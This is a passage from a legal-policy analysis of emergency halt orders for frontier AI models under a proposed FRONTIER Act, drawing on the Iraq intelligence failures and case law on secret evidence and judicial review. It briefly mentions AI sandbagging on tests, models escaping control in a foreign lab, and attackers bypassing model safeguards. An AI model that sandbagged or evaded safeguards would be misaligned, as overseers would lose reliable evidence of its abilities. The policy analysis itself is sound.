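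Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had also more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The analysts did not know this, so they may have mistaken some of the increase in photographs for an increase in activity. Curveball's claims about biological weapons also influenced the assessment of chemical weapons. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to think that Iraq had little left, but they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

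The public paper that the CIA released the same month left out further doubts that were in the classified estimate. The White House had asked for a public paper in May, before anyone requested the classified estimate, and staff later tried to make the two texts match. They dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgments. An appendix by the Australian Parliament, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, marks the words missing from the public version.

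The classified summary begins "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), drops "We judge that" and begins "Iraq has continued". In the classified text, the agencies judged that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts and admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects. The public paper stated as fact that Baghdad was hiding large portions of those efforts. It disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's nuclear experts.

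### Bad analysis and public exaggeration

The inquiries distinguish between analysts who claimed more than the evidence supported and politicians who claimed more than the analysts had. The Senate committee's July 2004 report dealt with the analysts and found that their main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, Kerr 2004).

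The committee did not finish comparing politicians' speeches with the intelligence until June 2008. It concluded that several of the administration's claims lacked support in the intelligence available at the time, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. Claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda went beyond what the agencies believed. Statements about nuclear weapons broadly matched the estimate but left out the disagreements.

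The British government's September 2002 dossier had a similar problem. Butler's 2004 report found that its language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed (PBS, 2004). Tony Blair, the prime minister, may have strengthened that impression by calling the intelligence "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Butler also criticised how the dossier presented a claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, but he found no deliberate distortion by politicians. In 2016 the Chilcot inquiry concluded that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

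Accounts differ on whether politicians also pressed American analysts to change their conclusions. Neither the commission nor the CIA's ombudsman found evidence of this, but three Democratic senators on the intelligence committee wrote separately in 2004 that the analysts had worked under intense pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had not settled whether too much pressure from the White House had caused the problem.

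The commission relied largely on the analysts' own accounts, and people may not notice or admit that they gave way to pressure. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Two CIA analysts who later pressed for corrections said their managers made them leave their unit. However, the State Department's intelligence bureau did dissent. Allied services outside Washington's control also made many of the same mistakes, though partly because they shared intelligence.

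An emergency finding could fail in both ways. Analysts might overstate the danger to the Secretary of Commerce, and she might then overstate their conclusions in the written finding. An inspector general with access to the classified analysis could guard against the second failure by checking the public finding against that analysis before publication.

### The reforms

The agencies began to change their procedures before the commission reported. They now require the agency that collected a report to confirm the source's reliability before anyone uses the report in a national estimate. Defense HUMINT started attaching fabrication notices to the original reports. Since Butler's review, the front pages of Britain's joint assessments have carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a section of the Chilcot report.

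The most important American reform is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must also state how likely an event is and how confident they are in that judgment, in separate sentences because readers confuse the two. A report on Model B, the poorly understood model in the earlier example, might give a high probability of catastrophe but low confidence in that estimate.

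The 2015 version also gives words numerical ranges, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely." The range for "likely" includes judges' average figures for both preponderance of the evidence (about 55%) and clear and convincing evidence (about 75%). An official who must meet a particular standard of proof should therefore ask for a numerical probability as well as the word.

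The evidence that these reforms worked is limited. In 2007 the agencies reversed their view of Iran, judging with high confidence that it had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They published a table showing how their judgments had changed, and later findings by international inspectors broadly supported the new judgments. In 2022 the agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine but expected Kyiv to fall within days. A few such cases are not enough to show how much the directive improved accuracy.

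Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested in 2019 whether reviewers could apply the directive's standards consistently. They had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but averages across several reviewers had good reliability. The researchers recommended at least three reviewers for each report. Their study does not show that reports with higher ratings make better predictions.

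### What to require of an emergency finding

An AI statute could adopt some of these rules. The intelligence agencies should tell the Secretary how many separate people or instruments a claim comes from, and whether any American official has questioned the main source. If three allied services report that a laboratory has trained a dangerous model, all three may be repeating what one engineer said. The commission warned that services which share reports but hide their sources can confirm each other's mistakes. The developer may never see the intelligence, so checks inside the government matter more.

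The written finding should also record any dissent, including which agency disagreed and why. In 2002 the FBI's vote counted as much as the Energy Department's, even on nuclear technology. The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to disclose what the Under Secretary for AI Security advised. Congress could require the Secretary to publish any disagreement from the Under Secretary, with classified details removed if necessary. Any public summary should give the same probability and confidence level as the classified text.

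The hardest lesson to apply is that missing evidence does not prove concealment. The commission found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. A legislature may require a developer to prove its model safe, but analysts should still estimate the danger neutrally.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer is hiding a dangerous model, and inspectors would find such a model 60% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to 29%. If the developer hides things so well that inspectors would find the model only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%. Skill at concealment can make an empty search almost worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the search evidence of guilt. Deleted logs are evidence of guilt, because an innocent developer would be less likely to delete them.

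An official who treats high test scores as proof of danger and low scores as proof of sandbagging has a theory that no test could disprove, like the CIA's theory about the tubes. She should decide before the test what result would change her mind.

### Limits of the comparison

Unlike the invasion of Iraq, a halt order can be reversed, so evidence too weak to justify a war may still justify a brief halt, although a mistaken halt also does lasting harm. A halt is more like the inspections that resumed in Iraq in late 2002. Those inspectors concluded before the war that the aluminum tubes were probably for rockets.

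Officials can also test an AI model directly if they can get a copy, whereas much of the Iraqi evidence concerned things that nobody had seen. Testing does not always settle a dispute, however. The agencies had samples of the tubes, and the CIA hired contractors to spin them. When the results suggested the tubes were too weak for centrifuges, the CIA questioned the method. The contractors issued a correction, which the Energy Department rejected. Tests could show whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge, but not what Iraq wanted them for. Similarly, testing a model cannot show how someone plans to use it.

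The agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before, and their fear of being fooled again contributed to the errors of 2002. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer to having one than almost anyone expected. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 it admitted to making more than 30,000.

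A law that barred halts based on secret intelligence would prevent some mistakes like those of 2002 but make mistakes like those of 1990 more likely. Congress could instead let intelligence alone support an inspection or a provisional order. For a final order, it could require officials to have tested or seen some of the evidence themselves, unless the developer refused to let them in.

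## Secret evidence and how it can be tested

Officials who halt a model because of secret intelligence have to decide how much of that intelligence to show the developer. The developer usually understands its model better than anyone in government, so it is the most likely to spot a mistake. But sharing the evidence could expose an informant, or reveal that the government can read a foreign power's messages.

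### What officials might have to withhold

Classified evidence of an AI emergency could include:

- intercepted messages, such as terrorists discussing how they got past a model's safeguards;
- an informant's report that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a model's weights;
- news that a foreign laboratory lost control of a model, if an American developer is about to train one in the same way;
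- government tests in which a model correctly explained how to build a weapon.

A halt cannot recover stolen weights, so a theft is a better reason to restrict how the developer stores its next model than to order a halt. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would allow such a restriction, because an order can apply only while specified security measures are missing.

A person can see classified material only with a security clearance and a work-related need to know. Vetting can take months, while a provisional order would last at most 45 days. Some employees of large developers already have clearances, but they could not discuss the evidence with uncleared engineers who built the model. If the intelligence came from an ally, the Secretary of Commerce might also need the ally's permission to share it.

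A developer may learn little about the government's evidence even when nobody has cited secrecy. After the export directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### When the test result is the secret

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department run some of its AI tests in secret and give developers formal risk reports, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department also oversees the country's nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The same rule presumably covers text a model writes, so a developer might not be allowed to read its own model's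 answers.

Secrecy would make one part of a FRONTIER Act finding especially hard to dispute. A model's help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer would need to see the model's answer to check whether the same information was already public.

In 1979 the government used secret affidavits to persuade a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine's lawyers got clearances and read the affidavits but could not discuss them with the article's author, who had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

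Officials can sometimes help a developer fix a weakness without revealing secret information. Anthropic said in 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had given it a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, and that it had used the list to build a filter. But this kind of help does not let a developer dispute whether the weakness was serious enough to justify a halt.

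### The wind farms near a Navy site

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were planning wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks, temporarily stopped the construction. President Obama then gave Ralls 90 days to sell. Ralls had met officials and submitted evidence but had not seen the evidence against it.

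Ralls won its appeal in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), where the D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to answer that evidence. The court explained that the meetings were not enough because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, 2014).

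The court deferred completely on whether the wind farms were dangerous. It could not review the President's decision itself or make him explain his thinking on sensitive security questions. The government could also keep its classified evidence secret. According to Mondaq, the trial court then ordered officials to hand over the unclassified documents and let Ralls respond. The two sides settled in 2015.

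An AI developer could cite *Ralls* to demand every unclassified test, log and memo that the government relied on to order a halt. But if the decisive evidence was a classified intercepted message, the developer might read all of that material without learning why the government acted.

The ruling may also help developers challenge short orders. CFIUS's temporary order lasted only 57 days, but the court let Ralls challenge it afterwards, because Ralls might face another and such orders end before courts can fully review them. A developer could make the same argument about a 45-day provisional order.

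### Four documents with no named sources

Huzaifa Parhat, a member of China's Uighur minority, fled to a camp in Afghanistan in 2001 and was later held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay. In 2004, a military tribunal found that he had not fought the United States but still classified him as an enemy combatant. It reasoned that the camp belonged to a Uighur independence group that was associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban and was fighting the United States or its allies.

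The main evidence about the group came from four classified documents, three from the Defense Department and one from the State Department. In *Parhat, Huzaifa v. Gates, Robert*, Merrick Garland (2008) wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit that they were not enough, because they described events that had "reportedly" happened or that someone "suspected", almost always without identifying who had reported or suspected them.

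The government argued that several claims were reliable because at least three of the documents made them. Garland replied that repeating an allegation does not make it true. Many of the claims had identical wording, so the documents might all have copied a single source. Parhat also offered substantial support for his view that some key claims came from the Chinese government, which he had fled.

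The government also argued that its departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. Garland thought this came close to treating everything the government said as true, which would leave the court with nothing to review.

The rules in this case favoured the government. They required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the tribunal had to presume that the government's evidence was accurate unless something rebutted it. But the court held that both it and the tribunal had to be able to assess that evidence for themselves. This did not require the government to produce the raw intelligence in every case. The court suggested that officials could provide a summary, or show sensitive material to cleared lawyers or to the court alone. It ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing.

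A classified memo saying that a model "reportedly" helped someone build a weapon would have the same defect as those four documents. A court might still accept it, because Parhat's case concerned a detention statute and the FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" may require less proof. The D.C. Circuit also became more trusting of intelligence reports, holding 2–1 in *Latif v. Obama* (2011) that judges should presume officials had accurately recorded what a source told them, though not that the source was right.

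### TikTok and the evidence the justices did not use

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. TikTok argued that the law violated its right to free speech. In response, the government filed classified evidence that the company and its lawyers could not see.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, relying only on the public record. That record showed that TikTok collected large amounts of data about its 170 million American users and that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand data over.

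TikTok called such a demand unlikely, but the Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's prediction. It asked only whether the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The government did not have to show that China had already used TikTok to get Americans' data.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and was pleased that the Court had declined to consider the classified filing. He wrote that secret evidence presents "obvious constitutional concerns", but that Congress or the committee on court rules might find a fair way to handle it.

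The TikTok ruling does not prohibit secret evidence. The government had enough public evidence to win that case without it, but might not in an AI emergency. Courts might also defer less to a Secretary of Commerce who acts alone within days than they did to Congress, which acted after officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok.

Judges have sometimes let secret evidence decide a case. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American licences after reading the classified evidence. But in a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group's place on the American list of terrorist organisations, the same court said that none of its cases about the list had decided whether due process allows an order that depends critically on undisclosed evidence. The unclassified evidence, it explained, had been enough each time. A developer could argue that the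 question is still open for a halt order.

### Private review by a judge

The simplest way to test secret evidence is for a judge to read it alone and question the officials who gathered it. This is quick and protects the source, but the judge hears only one side. She may not know enough to ask whether a test network had a setup error or whether the answers were in a model's training data.

The court that approves secret surveillance in the United States usually hears only from the government. It approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. Page could not correct them because he did not know about the applications. In a halt case, the judge could appoint a technical expert with a security clearance to look for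 such errors.

Governments can also exaggerate the need for secrecy. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court held a secret hearing at the government's request. Its president, Lord Neuberger, said in 2013 that the hearing had turned out to be pointless. The court then struck down the order, partly because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond before issuing it.

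### Unclassified summaries

A developer can answer a summary of secret evidence only if the summary is specific. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined the detention of terrorism suspects. The government had told some of them about particular meetings and purchases, and the court thought this was enough for them to respond. Another suspect knew that the case against him involved large sums passing through his bank account, but he could not see the evidence connecting the money to terrorism. The court held that he could not effectively challenge the allegations.

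A developer could do little with a summary of secret evidence saying that its model "assists with biological weapons". If the summary said that testers using the public version had bypassed a named safeguard in 4 of 10 attempts on a particular day, the developer could search its logs, repeat the attack and show whether it had already fixed the fault.

The government writes the summary of its secret evidence, so it can leave out its own doubts, as the CIA did in its public paper on Iraq's weapons. A judge who has read the original should therefore check the summary before the developer receives it.

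### Special advocates

Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s, first in immigration cases involving national security. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the affected person in closed hearings. Unlike a judge, they can spend all their time looking for weaknesses in the government's case.

In 2006 a special advocate working on two terrorism cases noticed that the government's secret evidence in one case contradicted its secret evidence in the other about who had used a false passport. The discovery depended on luck, because the two cases could easily have had different advocates.

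Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they are helping, even to ask whether he has an alibi, unless the court allows it. Many of them opposed the government's plan to extend secret hearings to ordinary civil cases because they considered the procedure inherently unfair. Parliament approved the plan in 2013.

In an AI case, the restriction would prevent the advocate from consulting the developer's engineers after reading the secret evidence. An independent technical expert could help, but someone who had never worked with the model would miss things its makers would notice. The advocate could partly make up for this by questioning the engineers at length beforehand.

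The United States could instead let the developer's own cleared lawyers see the evidence, as lawyers for Guantánamo detainees often could. The developer's lawyers would have the same difficulty talking to uncleared clients. The executive branch would also decide who got a clearance, and courts rarely overturn those decisions. If the government were already in a dispute with the developer, as it was with Anthropic in early 2026, it could delay the lawyers' applications. A standing list of cleared lawyers and engineers would reduce delay and the opportunity for abuse.

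### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

At the hearing on a provisional order, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". The clause has no exception for classified material, though the same section would let her redact published orders to protect national security and send Congress a "classified annex".

A developer would argue that Congress deliberately chose not to allow secrecy at the hearing. Courts often draw that inference when a statute includes something in one place and omits it in another. The government would answer that the annex shows Congress expected some orders to rest on classified evidence. It could add that courts hesitate to force the release of secrets unless a statute clearly requires it. The developer has the better reading of the text, but a judge might be reluctant to enforce it if that meant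 exposing an informant.

If the decisive item of evidence is secret, the bill's literal text leaves the Secretary with poor choices. She can disclose the item to the developer, if the law on classified information allows it. She can leave it out and defend the order with weaker evidence, or let the order lapse. She could also rely on the item without disclosing it and uphold the order, because the bill leaves the final determination to her even if a hearing officer conducts the hearing. But a court could later find that she had broken the statute.

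An official might also use the secret report only as a lead and base the order on evidence she can disclose. If an informant says that hackers stole a model's weights on 3 December, investigators can ask the developer for its access logs from that week. This is good practice if the logs prove the theft, but an official could also use this approach to hide a doubtful source or an improper motive.

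The disclosure clause applies only to the hearing on the provisional order. When the Secretary issues or renews a final order, she must give the developer a written statement of its factual basis, but no clause requires her to disclose the underlying information. A secret report that arrived after the hearing could therefore support a halt lasting months without the developer seeing it. The bill also has no rule for how a court should handle classified evidence when it reviews a final order.

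Review by Congress would be a weak substitute for a hearing. The classified annex would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to the intelligence committees, which have more experience judging secret sources. No committee could overturn the order by itself, and the members would know less about the model than its developer does.

### How much a secret report should be able to justify

The most permissive position is that a finding may rest entirely on secret evidence if a judge has read it. Some dangers may be visible only to spies, and officials could not act on them if the law excluded secret evidence. *Jifry* supports this position, but the Page applications show how easily a judge can miss errors when nobody argues the other side.

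A stricter rule would require some unclassified evidence of the danger in addition to the secret evidence. This would give the developer something to answer and make invented emergencies harder to sustain. The European Court has similarly held that a detained suspect must know enough about the case against him to answer it. But the stricter rule would fail where no unclassified evidence could exist, for instance if the only sign of danger was an accident inside a closed foreign laboratory.

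The third approach is to let secret evidence support a provisional order but not a final one. The cost-of-error rule supports this approach when a report is alarming but unreliable. Suppose officials think a secret report is 30% likely to be true, and that if it is true, the model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Ignoring danger from other sources, the overall chance of catastrophe is 1.5%. If a halt costs $100 million a day, that chance is high enough to justify a 45-day halt, which requires 0.4%, but not a year-long halt, which requires 3.5%.

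The 45 days would also give officials time to look for evidence they could disclose. If they found none, the order would have to lapse even if the danger still seemed serious, and the bill would bar a second provisional order on the same facts. Congress could let a judge grant short extensions in such cases, after hearing a cleared advocate and technical expert argue against the government. The judge should grant one only if officials can explain how the source knew about the danger, because a report that merely asserts the danger has the same defect as the documents in Parhat's case.

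## How a court would review the finding

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a judge could pause or set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". She would not decide for herself whether the model was dangerous. Federal courts apply the same test to most agency decisions, so past cases give a fair idea of what the Secretary of Commerce would have to do to defend a halt.

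### Checking the official's reasoning

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to save about 12,000 lives a year. A new administration cancelled the order in 1981. By then carmakers planned to fit nearly every car with detachable automatic belts, and the department doubted that enough drivers would leave them attached. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation. All nine justices agreed that the department should at least have considered requiring airbags.

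The Court listed the usual ways an agency fails this test. The agency may rely on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignore an important part of the problem, or give an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Its conclusion may be too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. If the Secretary relied on a cyber test without mentioning that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, she would have ignored an important part of the problem.

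*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) suggests that the test can be strict. The EPA had written a plan to cut smog-forming pollution from 23 states, and critics warned that its limits might not make sense if some states dropped out. Courts then temporarily removed 12 of the states. The Supreme Court paused the plan 5–4 because the agency had not adequately explained why the same limits still suited the rest. Justice Barrett dissented, writing that the limits did not appear to depend on the number of states. A halt order could likewise fail if the Secretary does not answer a developer's objection, even a weak one.

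A court that finds the agency's reasoning inadequate can send the decision back without cancelling it. The decision then stays in force while the agency writes a better explanation, so a model might stay off even after its developer won the case. Courts are more likely to do this when cancelling the decision would be disruptive.

### Law, fact and prediction

In the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, although no permanent store existed. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption. It said a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science".

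The Commission had earned some of that deference. It had admitted that the assumption was uncertain and had overestimated the radiation from other stages of the process. It also had decades of experience with nuclear power, whereas the FRONTIER Act would create a new AI office at the Commerce Department. A court might defer less to that office's first predictions, particularly if the office did not admit any doubt in its written finding.

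Courts do not defer in this way on the meaning of a statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though Congress can still leave a choice to the agency, for instance by using a word like "appropriate".

One AI finding therefore contains parts that a court would treat very differently:

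| Part of the finding | Example | How a court would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Does "imminent" cover a harm that may be two years away? | The judge decides for herself |
| Fact | Did the model break into the test network in every run? | The record must contain evidence that a reasonable person could accept |
| Prediction | Will attackers use the model to cause over $1 billion in damage? | The judge largely accepts a well-explained estimate |

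In the earlier example, a powerful model sits on a poorly secured server, and thieves would need two years to build a weapon with it. The judge would check that security records supported the claim about the server and would probably accept the two-year estimate if officials explained it. But if she read "imminent" to mean the harm must be weeks away, the order would fail however good the evidence was.

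The boundaries are not always clear. Whether a 1% risk is "material" depends partly on what the word means and partly on a judgment about the risk, and the government would argue that Congress left that decision to the Secretary. She would also have a reason to describe doubtful facts as predictions. For example, the statement "The model can break into hardened company networks" is worded as a fact but is partly a prediction when the only evidence comes from a simulation.

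### The National Guard cases

President Trump's use of the National Guard in 2025 tested how closely judges would examine the facts behind a claim of urgency. In June he took control of about 4,000 California Guard members during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. The statute he relied on allows this when, among other grounds, the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The government argued that courts could not review his decision at all.

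The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) but adopted a very deferential test. It asked whether the decision reflected a plausible assessment of the facts and law within a "range of honest judgment". The government probably met the test, because protesters had thrown concrete and Molotov cocktails and used a dumpster as a battering ram against a federal building.

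Judge Karin Immergut applied the same test in *Oregon v. Trump* (2025) and ruled against the president. The protests at Portland's immigration building had been small and mostly calm in the weeks before he ordered the deployment, though he had called the city "war ravaged". She called his determination "simply untethered to the facts". Two of three appeals judges disagreed, reasoning that the president could also consider violence from earlier months. The full Ninth Circuit then threw out their ruling, and Immergut permanently blocked the deployment in November after a three-day trial.

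Government lawyers told the appeals court that 115 federal protective officers had gone to Portland, a sign of how stretched the force was. The fuller fact-finding in that case exposed the error, and the lawyers admitted that the figure was wrong. A judge who reads only an agency's own record may never discover an error like that.

The Supreme Court then decided a similar dispute about Chicago mainly on the law. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), it refused for the time being to let the deployment go ahead. It said that "regular forces" probably meant the military, and that the government had not shown that the military could lawfully have enforced the laws there. That reading made the level of violence at the protests much less important.

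A Secretary of Commerce should expect less deference than the president received in Los Angeles. The Ninth Circuit based its test on old cases about a president's power to call out the militia, whereas the FRONTIER Act would apply the ordinary test from *State Farm*.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The closest precedent for an AI halt is the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, because two courts reviewed much the same evidence and reached opposite results. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation before a federal judge in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

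The San Francisco judge blocked the first designation that month. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the Pentagon's own records listed the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. In August the judge ruled for Anthropic again, this time permanently. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) notes that officials had kept negotiating with the company they called a potential saboteur, telling it "we are very close here", and were discussing sensitive uses of its new Mythos model. She found this inconsistent with "a genuine fear" of sabotage and held the designation arbitrary and capricious.

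A developer could use the same kind of evidence against a halt order. If the Secretary called a model an imminent catastrophic risk while other agencies were expanding their use of it, a court would want to know why. The government might have a good reason, for example that its own copy ran on an isolated network, but it should state that reason in the written finding.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1. The statute in the San Francisco case concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the statute in the D.C. case also covered anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words, such as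 "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited "manipulate" to hostile or deceptive acts.

That reading made the government's case much easier to prove. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, so the government did not have to prove what the company intended. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's action and said that it "reasonably feared" Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work the military needed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the San Francisco ruling. Both rulings remained in force in October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

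The majority also accepted a broad remedy. The statute required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic said an ordinary contract termination would have damaged its reputation less. The majority doubted that and accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. A Secretary might make the same argument for switching off a whole model when only one of its abilities was known to be dangerous.

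At the hearing in May, two of the judges seemed to regard AI's unpredictability as a reason to trust the government. Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same argument would help the Secretary defend a halt order, but it applies to every frontier model, so a finding based on unpredictability alone would not distinguish a dangerous model from any other.

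The D.C. Circuit's deference may not carry over fully to a halt order. The Pentagon was choosing what to buy for itself, while a halt order would stop everyone from using a model. The court also gave weight to the country being at war. In April, the same three judges refused to suspend the ban while *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was pending. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a conflict (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

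### When a court could first act

The D.C. Circuit took 200 days from Anthropic's petition to decide the company's case, even on an expedited schedule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the provisional order and the first final order together would last at most 135 days.

Day 0 in the table is the day the developer receives the provisional order. The table assumes that the Secretary uses all the time the bill gives her and that the developer sues on the day of the final order.

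| Event | No hearing requested | Hearing requested on day 1 | Hearing requested on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing | None | Day 31 | Day 40 |
| Last day to issue a final order, before the provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| Deadline for the court to set a schedule | Day 55 | Day 48 | Day 55 |
| First final order lapses | Day 135 | Day 128 | Day 135 |

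The Secretary would largely control when a judge first saw the case, because no court could review or pause a provisional order until she had issued a final one. A developer that did not ask for a hearing might get to court sooner, since the Secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11. But she would not have to issue it that soon, and the developer would have given up its only right to see all her evidence.

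She could also avoid review altogether by letting the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The text gives the developer no way to challenge a lapsed order, even though the model might have been off for 45 days. In *Ralls*, by contrast, the company could challenge a temporary order after it had ended. Congress could fix this by letting a court review an expired provisional order.

The bar on early review exempts constitutional claims, but only those alleging that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act" violates the Constitution. A developer could immediately argue that Congress had no power to create such orders. It is less clear whether it could also argue at that stage that this particular order was revenge for its criticism of the president. The developer would cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which a former CIA employee sued over his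 dismissal and the Supreme Court held that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

The bill would let a judge pause the final order "only if the court determines" that it is unlawful. Courts can normally suspend an agency's action when the challenger will probably win, as the Supreme Court did in *Ohio v. EPA*. Read literally, the bill would require the judge to reach a definite conclusion that the order is unlawful before pausing it. If the order lasts 90 days, much of that time could pass before she does.

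The Constitution often allows the government to act first and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), mining companies challenged a law that required federal inspectors to stop work immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld the procedure. It accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, but thought the criteria were specific enough to limit mistakes and noted that a company could get relief quickly. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the company could then go to court.

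The government could cite *Hodel* to defend provisional orders in general, but the FRONTIER Act's procedure is slower than the one in that case. The developer could wait 30 days for a decision and longer for a judge. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing after the action because the Pentagon needed to act quickly, while the San Francisco judge held that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this dispute because it requires notice before a provisional order unless the danger is too imminent for that.

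The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would move faster. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider the order, and if she did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for a second order first. The shutdown would continue in the meantime unless the court paused it.

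### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic's AEGIS draft would require the government to persuade a judge before any halt. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If two competent experts put the risk at 0.01% and 5%, a judge reviewing a FRONTIER Act order could uphold it because the Secretary had reasonably relied on the higher estimate. Under the AEGIS draft, the judge would have to decide which estimate to accept. If she could not, the government would lose because it would bear the burden of proof.

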